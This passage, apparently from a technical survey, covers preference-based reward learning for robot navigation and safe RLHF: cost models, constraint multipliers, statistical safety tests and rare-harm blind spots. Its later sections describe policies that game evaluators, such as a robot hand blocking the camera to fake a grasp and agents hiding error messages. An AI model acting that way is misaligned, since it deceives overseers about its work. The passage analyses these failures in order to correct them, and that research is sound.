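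A related method has done well in longer tests. Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *CREStE*, also asked people about alternative paths, in scenes chosen for their difficulty. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of behavior, and treated an expert's path as the good example and the alternatives as bad ones. This produces a map of rewards for the ground around the robot, which an ordinary planner uses to choose a path. In tests over kilometers of city streets and parks, their robot needed 70% fewer human interventions than the best existing methods, and only one on a two-kilometer route in a new area. These results support using alternative paths, but they aren't evidence for the Bradley-Terry loss, which the method doesn't use.

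### HALO turns yes-or-no answers into rankings

Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025), who later developed CHOP, built a reward model in *HALO* without asking anyone to compare paths. Annotators saw a camera image and answered whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving poorly. They could keep the same answers from frame to frame until the scene changed, which made annotation much faster.

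Software then turns the answers into a ranking. It lays out a grid of speeds and turning rates around the operator's action, and each action's score falls exponentially with its distance from that one. If the answers favor one direction, actions in that direction receive at least 95% of the total score. The operator's action ranks first unless the annotator reported danger. In that case, the researchers replace it with a correction, usually a slower speed and a sharp turn, and the formula makes all the scores negative. Taken literally, this reverses the rest of the ranking, so the actions most similar to the correction come last.

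The researchers fitted the reward model to these rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss. The resulting score combines people's judgments of what is possible in a scene with the researchers' assumption that actions close to the operator's are better. The training data included about 140,000 images. Because almost all the drives in SCAND are successful, the researchers added about 100 short recordings that stop just before a collision or other unsafe behavior.

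HALO uses DINOv2, an earlier version of CHOP's encoder, and both encoders are frozen and vision-only. Unlike CHOP, HALO calculates where the robot's path would appear in the image and uses that region to weight the features.

The researchers used the reward to train policies on recorded data with two algorithms, IQL and TD3-BC. They also added it to DWA, a classical planner that normally relies on LiDAR. Each cell in the table gives a wheeled robot's success rate over ten runs.

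| Method | Outdoor crosswalk | Low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWA with LiDAR | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Handwritten reward, IQL | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| HALO reward, IQL | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| HALO reward, TD3-BC | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| HALO reward in DWA | 70% | 70% | 40% |

With IQL, the learned reward led to 25 successes in 30 runs, while the handwritten reward led to 6, even though it used LiDAR distances. This is strong evidence that the learned reward is better than that particular handwritten formula. The choice of algorithm mattered about as much, since the same learned reward led to only 9 successes with TD3-BC. The classical planner matched or beat HALO's best policy in two of the three places, but failed in the hallway because LiDAR did not detect the glass.

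HALO reports several faults. Versions of the model saved at different points in training had different strengths, which only became clear in testing. The robot sometimes failed in places it had handled before when the lighting was different. It also sometimes avoided an obstacle, then turned back into it once the obstacle had left the camera's view.

### Rule-based labels and small sets of human labels

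*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces human labelers with software that compares two short clips of a simulated robot in a crowd. If only one clip contains a collision, the other wins, with a label of 0.9 instead of 1. Otherwise, the clip with more progress toward the goal wins, with a label of about 0.7. Time spent dangerously close to a pedestrian shifts that label by less than 0.08 in either direction.

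Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these labels pushes the score gap toward log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2, when one clip has a collision, and toward log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, when the clips differ only in progress. The rules put collisions strictly first, but a single score can only give them more weight than progress. If neither robot collides, the one that made more progress always wins under the rules, even if it spent the whole clip too close to people.

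The researchers trained policies with three algorithms and tested each policy in 500 simulated cases with six pedestrians. These are the success rates:

| Source of the reward | IQL | CQL | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten formula | 93.4% | 36.4% | 82.4% |
| Human preference labels | 93.2% | 82.6% | 62.2% |
| SPLC's rules | 94.6% | 95.4% | 90.6% |

The differences with IQL are small enough to be due to chance, while those with the other two algorithms are large. These results don't show that rules are better than people in general. The reward with human labels came from another group's method, so the rewards may differ in more than their labels. The tests also measured collisions and arrival at the goal, which are the first two criteria in the rules, but not whether people found the robot considerate. Chen and colleagues report only a small demonstration on a real robot, which passed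 five pedestrians without a collision.

Rewards learned from small sets of human labels can work, but the results depend on the details of training. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* had people compare 350 pairs of paths in a simulated off-road environment, then added the learned score, with a small weight, to a handwritten reward for reaching the goal safely. The handwritten reward alone gave a success rate of 67.5%. Adding a score learned only from the comparisons gave 66.7% or 65.0%, depending on the weight.

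The score became useful when the researchers also penalized large rewards and sudden changes in reward. Success then rose to 75.0% at the lower weight and 81.7% at the higher one. Many different step rewards fit the comparisons, and the penalty selects a smooth one. Using the annotators' reasons as extra labels also helped, though less consistently. In a blind test at the higher weight, three annotators chose paths from the comparison-only version 23% of the time and paths from the version with the penalty 82%.

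Choosing the comparisons carefully also helps when there are few labels. *CRED* (2026) describes a method that designs both the paths people compare and the scenes in which the paths appear. In a user study, the method recovered the true reward more consistently than two existing methods, both for navigation and for a tabletop task.

### Vision-language models that choose a path

A vision-language model can also pick a path without producing a score. Before building their system, Fang and colleagues tested the idea with 54 people. Experts drew three or four possible paths on images from SCAND, and each participant chose the one that best matched their walking preference and social norms. The researchers then asked a vision-language model the same question 12 times per image.

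On most images, the model's two most frequent choices matched the paths that people chose most. This is encouraging, but the test is not demanding. If people have one clear favorite, two paths picked at random will include it half the time when there are four paths and two thirds of the time when there are three. People also disagreed with one another on many images, so there was often no single right answer.

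In the finished system, a planner uses LiDAR and predictions of where people will walk to produce three to six collision-free paths. The vision-language model only picks among these paths based on etiquette, and a separate controller handles moment-to-moment avoidance. This division of labor is sensible because when the researchers asked a vision-language model to draw a path itself, it often drew a straight line to the goal and ignored obstacles.

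GPT-4o was too slow for a moving robot, so the researchers used its choices on 4,851 images to fine-tune a smaller model, Qwen-2.5 7B. The training labels therefore came from GPT-4o, and the researchers used the 54 participants' choices only to check the idea.

The researchers tested the system on a four-legged robot in four staged scenes, with three runs per scene. It never entered the areas they had marked as off limits, such as the space around the ladder or between the photographer and the person posing. ViNT, one of the policies that CHOP adapts, spent an average of 12.3 seconds in the area around the ladder. The system has no memory, so it can miss a queue that extends beyond the camera's view.

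### Few vision-language rewards learn from people's choices

No published navigation reward model appears to combine a fine-tuned vision-language backbone with preference pairs labeled by people. HALO and CHOP learn from human answers but use vision-only encoders. Robometer has a fine-tuned vision-language backbone, but its videos mostly show robots handling objects, and most of its pairs come from software. So there is little evidence on whether the knowledge in a vision-language model would help a reward model learn people's preferences about paths.

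DriveCritic comes closest. Song and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to choose between two paths for a car, and its choices matched the human label on 76% of 1,166 test pairs. But one person, the paper's main author, labeled all the test pairs. The 4,564 training pairs had no human labels. For just over half, the researchers assumed that the path a human had driven was better, and GPT-5 labeled the rest. The labeler preferred the human-driven path in 78% of the test pairs, so always choosing that path would have scored slightly higher than the model, although the model isn't told which path a human drove. Like Robometer's preference head, DriveCritic doesn't score paths individually.

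In other work on driving, *VL-DPO* (2026) uses a vision-language model to generate preference pairs, then tunes a policy on them with DPO. This worked better than imitating only the path that people had rated highest, which fits CHOP's finding that comparisons can add something to a single good example. *DriveReward* (2026) argues that preference data alone is not enough to evaluate a driving path fully.

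Developers can also write the social rules themselves and focus on the training data. *SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language policy on seven million samples, including 1.2 million images on which people had outlined the areas where it is acceptable to walk. It then used reinforcement learning with a handwritten reward for staying away from all other areas. In simulation, the policy reached its goal in 86.1% of tests, compared with 45.6% for ViNT and 43.3% for GNM. The amount of data may explain much of this lead. Nobody has tested the policy against one trained on CHOP's reward.

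## Can a score learned from rankings express a safety limit?

Annotators for CHOP compared pairs of robot paths and picked the safer or more appropriate one. Their labels rank the two paths but don't record whether either is safe enough, which a safety limit requires. Suppose that in one pair the robot passes a pedestrian at a distance of either two meters or one meter, and in another it either brushes the pedestrian's sleeve or knocks the pedestrian over. Both paths may be acceptable in the first pair and neither is in the second, but both pairs produce the same kind of label, a winner and a loser.

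Bradley-Terry scores have no zero point to mark where acceptable paths begin, and collecting more pairs doesn't add one. Annotators can supply the missing information if asked, as they did with CHOP's "both bad" answer, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss can't use it.

### Putting a limit on harm

A single score also lets a gain of one kind offset harm of another. If a delivery robot's score rises by 1 point for each second it saves and falls by 20 points when it brushes against someone, contact raises its score whenever it saves more than 20 seconds. Raising the penalty to 200 points moves that threshold to 200 seconds but doesn't remove it. Chatbots face a similar trade-off. According to *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), language models trained with RLHF may put too much weight on helpfulness, making them less safe.

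A constrained objective measures harm separately, as a cost, and sets a limit d:

maximize the average reward, subject to: average cost ≤ d

A policy that has reached the limit can't offset more harm with more reward. In the standard version, an engineer defines the cost, for example as 1 for every collision. When harm is hard to define, developers can train a cost model on people's judgments instead.

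The limit applies to an average, so it is weaker than a limit on every output. A robot that causes a cost of 50 in one run out of 100, and no cost otherwise, has the same average cost as one that causes a cost of 0.5 in every run.

### How Safe RLHF fixes the zero point

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this objective to chatbots in *Safe RLHF*. Their annotators first labeled each reply as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then compared two replies to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide which quality mattered more. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organized answer wins on helpfulness, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks wins on harmlessness.

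The researchers trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the helpfulness comparisons. They trained the cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together. Let C₁ be the cost of the more harmful reply and C₂ the cost of the other, and let s be +1 for a reply labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The loss for a pair is:

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁ × C₁) − log σ(s₂ × C₂)

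The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the more harmful reply as the winner. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below zero. If two safe replies have costs of −1 and −3, the loss is 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged, but the other terms raise the loss to 6.27.

Each safety label also works as a Bradley-Terry comparison. For each prompt, Dai and colleagues imagine a reply exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. Labeling a real reply unsafe amounts to judging it more harmful than the imaginary one. The probability of that judgment is σ(C − 0), where C is the real reply's cost. Because the boundary reply has a cost of 0 for every prompt, the labels give costs for different prompts a common zero, which comparisons between replies to the same prompt cannot provide.

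### A price for harm that adjusts itself

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible replies, so they required the average cost to be at most −d, where d is a margin the developers choose.

To enforce the limit on average cost, they trained the policy to maximize reward − λ × cost, where the multiplier λ is never negative. The algorithm raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. It alternates between updating the policy and updating λ.

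In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe λ as a shadow price for harm. They also show that, under a KL penalty, the best policy for any λ follows the formula that DPO starts from, but with the reward replaced by reward − λ × cost. Raising λ never increases the average cost, so developers can find the right value with a simple search.

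Suppose a chatbot is at first equally likely to give either of two replies to a prompt. The harmful reply has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the safe one has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. With the penalty constant β at 1, the odds of the harmful reply are exp(1 − 3λ).

| λ | Share of harmful replies | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 1.19 |
| 0.564 | 33% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 12% | −0.64 |
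| 1.456 | 3% | −0.90 |

If the limit is zero, λ settles at 0.564, and the chatbot still gives the harmful reply a third of the time, because two safe replies with a cost of −1 offset each harmful reply with a cost of 2. The constraint stops helpfulness from offsetting harm, but it lets very safe replies offset it. A margin of 0.9 cuts the share of harmful replies to 3%. The right margin depends on how far below zero the cost model scores safe replies, which the safety labels don't determine.

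Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, in three rounds of labeling and training. From the second round on, researchers attacked the chatbot with prompts meant to draw out harmful replies and added the successful prompts to the data. Human evaluators found the chatbot significantly more helpful and less harmful after training. The adjustable multiplier balanced the two goals better than a fixed weight did. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that similar training lowered the same chatbot's cost scores and raised its reward scores, both computed by learned models.

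These 2023 results come from a small model, but the method has also performed well in later comparisons. When Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues tested several methods on Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by both GPT-4o-mini and a pair of public reward and cost models. The public models came from Safe RLHF's developers, so the GPT-4o-mini scores are a useful check, although its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated.

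### Safe RLHF for images

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that take images together with text. People looking at the same image focused on different parts of it and disagreed about what was safe, so the researchers replaced the safe-or-unsafe label with one that grades unsafe replies as minor, moderate or severe harms. They also added a weight k to the safety terms of the cost model's loss, so developers can set how much those terms count relative to the comparisons.

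Training was unstable at first, and the multiplier λ could grow until the model collapsed, so the researchers capped it. In the run they describe, the original model exceeded the safety limit, and λ quickly rose to its cap. It stayed there while unsafe replies became rarer, moved up and down while the cost was near the limit, and then fell to zero. When the researchers fixed λ instead, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish.

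The paper reports gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. These seem to be relative to the 50% win rate expected of two equally good models, which would make the win rates about 67%. Averaged over the three models and five benchmarks in the paper's main table, the trained model's win rate against the original was 68% on safety and 72% on helpfulness, with GPT-4o as the judge. On the researchers' own benchmark, one model trained for safety alone won 95.7% of safety comparisons, against 57.9% for the constrained version.

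Harm was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly and the cost model only 54.5%. With 30,000 pairs, the cost model ranked 80.4% correctly and gave 89.7% of replies a score with the correct sign.

### A statistical test before release

Safe RLHF tries to meet the limit during training but doesn't establish that the finished policy meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test on prompts set aside for the purpose. The test calculates an upper bound on the policy's average cost:

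upper bound = mean cost + t × (standard deviation / √n)

Here n is the number of test prompts, and t depends on how much risk of error the developers accept. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. Suppose the limit is zero and the accepted risk of error is 10%, which makes t about 1.3. A policy with a mean cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 3 would have a bound of 0.19 on 100 prompts and fail. With the same mean and standard deviation on 4,000 prompts, the bound would be −0.14 and the policy would pass. To make a pass more likely, the researchers also train the policy under a stricter limit by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the policy's average cost.

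The algorithm provably has at most the chosen probability of returning a policy above the limit. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Someone searching for harmful prompts would break the second assumption.

In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned a policy above the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 straight successes would happen about 4% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence for the guarantee. In a separate experiment with five limits from 0 to −12, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but the researchers ran the experiment only once.

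The guarantee, however, concerns the learned cost, which has no meaningful zero. The researchers trained the cost model on comparisons alone and deliberately left out Safe RLHF's safety terms. Adding 10 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, but could make a policy that passed the test fail it. The test controls the error from using a limited number of prompts, but the labels don't connect a cost of zero to what people consider safe. Training the cost model with safety labels would provide that connection without changing the statistical test.

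### Can ranking pressure make a safe answer look unsafe?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons can outweigh the safety labels in Safe RLHF's cost model. When annotators compare two safe replies, they must still mark one as more harmful, and the loss pushes that reply's cost up. K replies have K safety labels but K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of labels.

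Their example has a very safe reply with a cost of −0.9 and another safe reply that annotators always judge slightly more harmful. With N comparisons between them and K labels calling the second reply safe, the part of the loss that depends on its cost, C, is:

loss = −N log σ(C + 0.9) − K log σ(−C)

At the minimum, the upward push from the comparisons equals the downward push from the labels:

N / (1 + exp(C + 0.9)) = K σ(C)

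N / K = σ(C) × (1 + exp(C + 0.9))

For C = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.525 × 3.718, or about 1.95. Five replies have ten pairs, so N / K = 2 and the exact solution is C = 0.12. The cost model would classify this reply as unsafe even though every annotator had labeled it safe.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result assumes that the safest reply's cost stays at −0.9. In real training that cost can change too, and both kinds of label push it down. The table shows the full loss for ten comparisons and five safety labels on each reply.

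| Cost of the safest reply | Cost of the other safe reply | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.12 | 8.56 |
| −4 | −2 | 1.99 |
| −10 | −5 | 0.10 |

The loss approaches zero as both costs fall and the gap between them widens. The labels don't conflict, because one reply can be more harmful than another while both have costs below zero.

The example also counts labels differently from Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues' loss uses a safety label for each reply in every comparison, so the second reply gets as many safety labels as comparisons. Even if the safest reply's cost stays at −0.9, the loss is then lowest at C = −0.45, halfway between that cost and zero. The example also uses all ten comparisons on one pair. If they instead covered every pair among five replies, each reply would appear in only four.

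The counterexample therefore doesn't reveal a structural flaw in combining comparisons with safety labels. A real cost model could still have this problem if its network can't lower one cost without changing others, if training stops early, or if annotators disagree about what is safe.

Pandit and colleagues show that Safe RLHF's cost model rejects many safe replies. On 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF policy, it rated only 94 as safe. Their own classifier rated 786 as safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those ratings. The Safe RLHF model gave a positive cost of 0.80 to a reply advising someone without a lockpick to call a locksmith or wait. The researchers attribute such errors partly to alarming keywords, but their tests don't separate that cause from ranking pressure.

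The classifier learns from 2,500 replies labeled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons between them. These labels provide a clear threshold but don't record severity, so a reply that is clearly but mildly harmful can score as high as one that is clearly catastrophic. Comparisons could at least rank those two replies, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of label.

The method also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty on any average cost above the limit:

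average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d)

Keeping the average cost far below the limit earns nothing extra here, whereas it would under a fixed multiplier. The paper proves that if rewards lie between −R and R, a penalty of λ ≥ R / ε keeps the average cost at most ε above the limit. The proof assumes that some policy within the limit has a nonnegative average reward. Without that assumption, λ has to be twice as large. "Certifiable" refers to the average of learned costs, not to individual replies.

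On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the new policy to Safe RLHF's on harmlessness 677 times to 455, and on helpfulness 602 times to 503. The policy used both the new classifier and the new penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. With λ = 30, the researchers' own classifier placed every test reply within the safe range, but many replies became less helpful.

### The same ranking can hide a different average

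A cost model can rank every output correctly and put each one on the right side of the limit, but still get the average cost wrong. Suppose a robot makes five runs with a cost limit of 10.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 80 | 20 |
| Learned cost | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 6.4 |

The learned costs agree with the true costs on all ten comparisons and all five safety labels. But the policy's true average cost is twice the limit, while its learned average cost is well within it, so constrained training would accept this policy.

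In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that this problem is common because harm is often heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large values account for much of the average. A robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position afterward, so one accident can lead to several. They say that Bradley-Terry cost models tend to learn a more symmetric distribution and so underestimate these extreme costs.

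The Bradley-Terry formula allows the costs of different runs to have any distribution, including an asymmetric one. It assumes symmetry only in the noise that affects a choice between two runs. If people's choices were noisy in the way the model assumes, how often they chose one run over another would reveal the gaps between costs as well as their order. But Li and colleagues assume error-free labels, which contain only the order. The network and the training procedure therefore determine how far apart the costs end up, and the claim that they end up too close together needs experimental evidence.

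Their remedy is a dead zone of width δ above the limit, which they set at zero. The loss for a safe run stays the same, while the loss for an unsafe run now pushes its cost past δ instead of just past zero:

safe run: loss = −log σ(−C)

unsafe run: loss = −log σ(C − δ)

With δ = 1, an unsafe run at C = 0 has a gradient of 0.73 instead of 0.50. The full method keeps the usual comparison loss and adds a term that rewards variance in the costs, because nearly equal costs give the policy little to learn from. The researchers first train the cost model on existing labels. They then label some of the policy's runs and adjust δ until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labeled share.

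They tested the method on six simulated robot tasks with known true costs. The baselines were RLSF, which learns whether each step is safe or unsafe, and Safe RLHF's cost learning, adapted for robots. They also trained an oracle policy on the true costs. The table shows the average true cost and, in parentheses, the return, which measures success at the task.

| Task and cost limit | Oracle | Dead zone | Safe RLHF's cost learning | RLSF |
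|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push an object, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Press a button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

The dead-zone method kept its average below the limit on these three navigation tasks and on three others that limited a robot's speed. The adapted Safe RLHF method exceeded the limit on five of the six. RLSF was so cautious that it accomplished little in navigation. The dead-zone method also stayed within the limit on two simulated driving tasks. The distribution of its learned costs was closer to the true one.

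These results support the complete method, but the dead zone may not explain all of the improvement. When the researchers trained the cost model only on existing labels, the policy's average cost was above the limit on both the goal task (22.7) and the pushing task (37.5). Adding fresh labels brought both costs back under the limit. The dead zone's width also matters, since δ = 0.1 helped only a little and δ = 2 made the policy too cautious. Li and colleagues also tried giving the standard method a stricter limit on the goal task. This lowered the true cost, but with a worse balance between cost and return. Developers who have only preference labels also wouldn't know how much stricter to make the limit.

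The paper's proof shows less than its experiments. It covers only the safety loss and assumes that training can change each run's cost directly, although a real network's weights affect the costs of many runs. From the same starting cost, the dead-zone loss pushes an unsafe run's cost up harder at every step, so the cost stays higher than under the ordinary loss. The researchers conclude that the learned cost distribution has a heavier right tail, with more runs above any given positive cost.

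But the increase can never exceed δ. The dead-zone cost minus δ follows the same update rule as the ordinary cost but starts δ lower. Since the rule preserves order at normal learning rates, this difference never exceeds the ordinary cost. In the five-run example, a dead zone of width 1 could raise the learned cost of the last run from 12 to at most 13, while the true cost is 80. The proof therefore shows that unsafe runs get somewhat higher costs, but not that the costs match the true ones or that the average is right. Matching the share of unsafe runs doesn't ensure this either, because an unsafe run counts once whether its cost is 12 or 80.

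### Asking people how much worse

Another remedy is to ask people how much better one option is than another. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a person sort a robot's paths into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and then say how the gaps between the groups compare. Sorting takes less work than comparing every pair, since it implies a preference between any two paths from different groups.

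Their model subtracts a margin m from the better path's score in the Bradley-Terry formula, much as Llama 2's reward model did for strong preferences:

P(A beats B) = σ(β × (average reward of A − average reward of B) − m)

In this formula, β sets how consistently people choose the better path. The researchers try several sets of margins and keep the one whose learned rewards best reproduce the relative gaps the person described.

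The method was tested on a simulated point moving toward a goal past two forbidden areas, with true penalties of −10 and −100. Its inputs were 60 paths from each group and an approximate ratio, with the gap between bad and very bad about four times the gap between good and bad. Without margins, it identified both forbidden areas but underestimated how much worse the second one was. With margins, the estimated penalties were much closer to the true ones. A simulated robot arm with penalties of −20 and −100 gave similar results.

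These tests made the problem considerably easier by giving the method the reward for approaching the goal and the penalty for each extra step, which set a scale for the unknown penalties. The margins it was given also matched the true rewards, whereas people may find it hard to say whether hitting a person is four times or four hundred times worse than scraping a wall. Even with accurate margins, the penalty is only one part of the total reward, so a robot will still cross a forbidden area if it gains enough by doing so.

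## Which dangers do comparisons of visible behavior miss?

Safety labels and margins help only with harms that annotators can see. A preference pair may never show an accident that is rare or happens out of view.

### A crash once in 1,000 runs

Suppose a robot can cross a lobby by a fast path or a slow one. The fast path saves 2 units of time, but the robot crashes on it once in 1,000 runs and loses 10,000 units each time. The average loss from crashes is therefore 10 units per run, so the fast path is 8 units worse than the slow one.

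Annotators watch one run of each path and choose the better run. In 999 of 1,000 comparisons, they see no crash and choose the fast path. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices scores the fast path higher by log(0.999 / 0.001), or about 6.9.

The annotators labeled every pair of runs they saw correctly. More labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of 6.9 more precise. The gap would be the same even if the penalty for a crash were 10 million units, since the run with the crash loses the comparison either way.

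This reward model scores a path before the robot drives it, as CHOP's does. A reward model that sees the finished run could give crashes a separate, low score, but that score would have to be extremely low. Let f be the score of a fast run without a crash, s the score of a slow run and c the score of a crash. A policy that maximizes its average score will choose the slow path only if:

0.999 × f + 0.001 × c < s

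s − c > 999 × (f − s)

If annotators choose an uneventful fast run over a slow one 90% of the time, the fast run scores 2.2 points higher (f − s = 2.2), and a crash has to score about 2,200 points below a slow run. Bradley-Terry training will not produce such a gap, because the gradient shrinks to about two billionths at a gap of only 20 points. Cost models have the same problem with heavy-tailed harms.

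### More runs, or more crashes

Suppose annotators watch several runs of each path and reject any path on which they see a crash. With 50 runs per path, they would see a crash only 4.9% of the time, and the fast path would still score 3.0 points higher. The two scores would be equal at 693 runs per path.

Software can simulate many runs of an action and summarize them. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 runs of each action a robot could take near pedestrians, and recorded features such as clearance, progress and collisions. They then generated preferences from artificial users, some of whom judged an action by its average result. Others followed prospect theory, a psychological model in which people give extra weight to losses and to rare events. With the model's standard settings, these users treat a 0.1% chance of a crash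 like a 2% to 4% chance.

The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry models that assumed either that users follow prospect theory or that they judge by simple averages. The model that assumed averages chose clearly worse actions when the users followed prospect theory, but it did better than the other model when they judged by averages. Developers therefore need to know how their annotators respond to risk, which they can't learn from artificial users.

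People's responses to a risk depend on how they learn about it. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, review experiments in which people choose between options such as a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds take the sure loss. Most who learn the odds by sampling the outcomes take the gamble, as if they gave the rare loss too little weight. For events with a probability of 5% or less, choices differed between the two ways of learning by an average of 13.3 percentage points.

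Annotators who watch many runs may underweight rare crashes, although prospect theory predicts that they would overweight them. Stating the crash rate as a number seems safer, but it may make annotators too cautious. The evidence comes from gambles, which are very different from a robot hitting someone. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* also points out that researchers have mostly studied rare outcomes and extreme outcomes separately.

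Developers also have to measure the crash rate first. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 runs without a crash.

Developers can instead collect failures deliberately, as HALO did with recordings that stop just before a collision. This can help the reward model recognize danger, but the developers then choose the share of failures in the data. If 10% of the clips of the fast path contain a crash, its lead over the slow path falls from 6.9 to 2.2, and if half of them do, the two paths tie. Neither result reflects the real accident rate, so developers still need separate evidence of how often crashes happen.

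### Behavior that only looks right

Even a common failure can escape notice if annotators have only a partial view. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to block the camera's view of the object, which looked like a successful grasp on video. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

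A small example shows why training favors the fake grasp. Suppose a hand that really tries to grasp a ball succeeds half the time, and its failures are obvious. A fake grasp looks identical to a successful one, and evaluators believe that any clip that looks like a successful grasp has a 90% chance of showing a real one. A real grasp is worth 1 point and anything else is worth 0.

| Behavior | True average value | Value judged from the video | Value judged with clear depth cues |
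|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to grasp the ball | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Faking a grasp | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

A policy trained on the judged value learns to fake, and more suspicious evaluators would not change this. If they thought only 20% of such clips were real, faking would still have the higher judged value, at 0.2 compared with 0.1 for trying. The depth cues work because they make the two behaviors look different.

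Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, generalize this result. They assume that an evaluator forms a belief about what happened from the visible evidence, then chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using the value expected under that belief. If the same events always look the same, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the judged value instead of the true one. For any policy:

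judged value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose training finds a policy that has a higher judged value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. The overestimate minus the underestimate must then be larger for the trained policy. This can happen in two ways, and at least one of them must occur:

- The overestimate is larger, which the researchers call deceptive inflation. The fake grasp is an example.
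- The underestimate is smaller, which they call overjustification. A robot might take a slow detour just to stay in view of the camera, so that evaluators give it full credit.

"Deceptive" doesn't imply that the policy intends to mislead anyone. Training finds high-scoring behavior, as it does when it exploits errors in a reward model, but in this case the reward model may predict the evaluators' choices perfectly.

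If developers know what evaluators believe when they see each clip, they can build those beliefs into the reward model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with the robot hand. If the evaluator approved of a clip because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, the credit should go to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball.

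Lang and colleagues tested this correction on four toy cases about installing software, in which an agent could hide error messages or fill the log with needless detail. Ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behavior in all four. The corrected version produced the right behavior in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction can fail when a real grasp and a fake one always look the same, because choices between clips then don't reveal the separate value of each. It also requires an accurate model of people's beliefs, and Lang and Forré consider an exact one unrealistic.

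Annotators can also be wrong about what the robot can do. Someone may prefer a path through a narrow gap because they assume the robot steers precisely. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) confirmed in a human study that beliefs about an agent's abilities affect preferences. It also warns that wrongly expecting perfect behavior after training can lead to catastrophic results.

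The reward model's input can also be incomplete. A camera image may look the same whether a corridor is empty or a pedestrian has just stepped behind a pillar. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study reward models that estimate such hidden facts from earlier observations. They prove a bound on the error with one term for the number of comparisons and another for mistakes about the hidden facts. More comparisons reduce only the first term.

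### Showing people the outcome

Another remedy is to let evaluators see what happens after the conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping chatbot. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator judges the conversation as soon as it ends. In their method, a language model first simulates the purchase and shows whether the product met the buyer's needs. Another part of the simulation plays the buyer and supplies the preference labels for training.

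The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in the two ways. The usefulness score is −1 for buying a product that fails the buyer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Result | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
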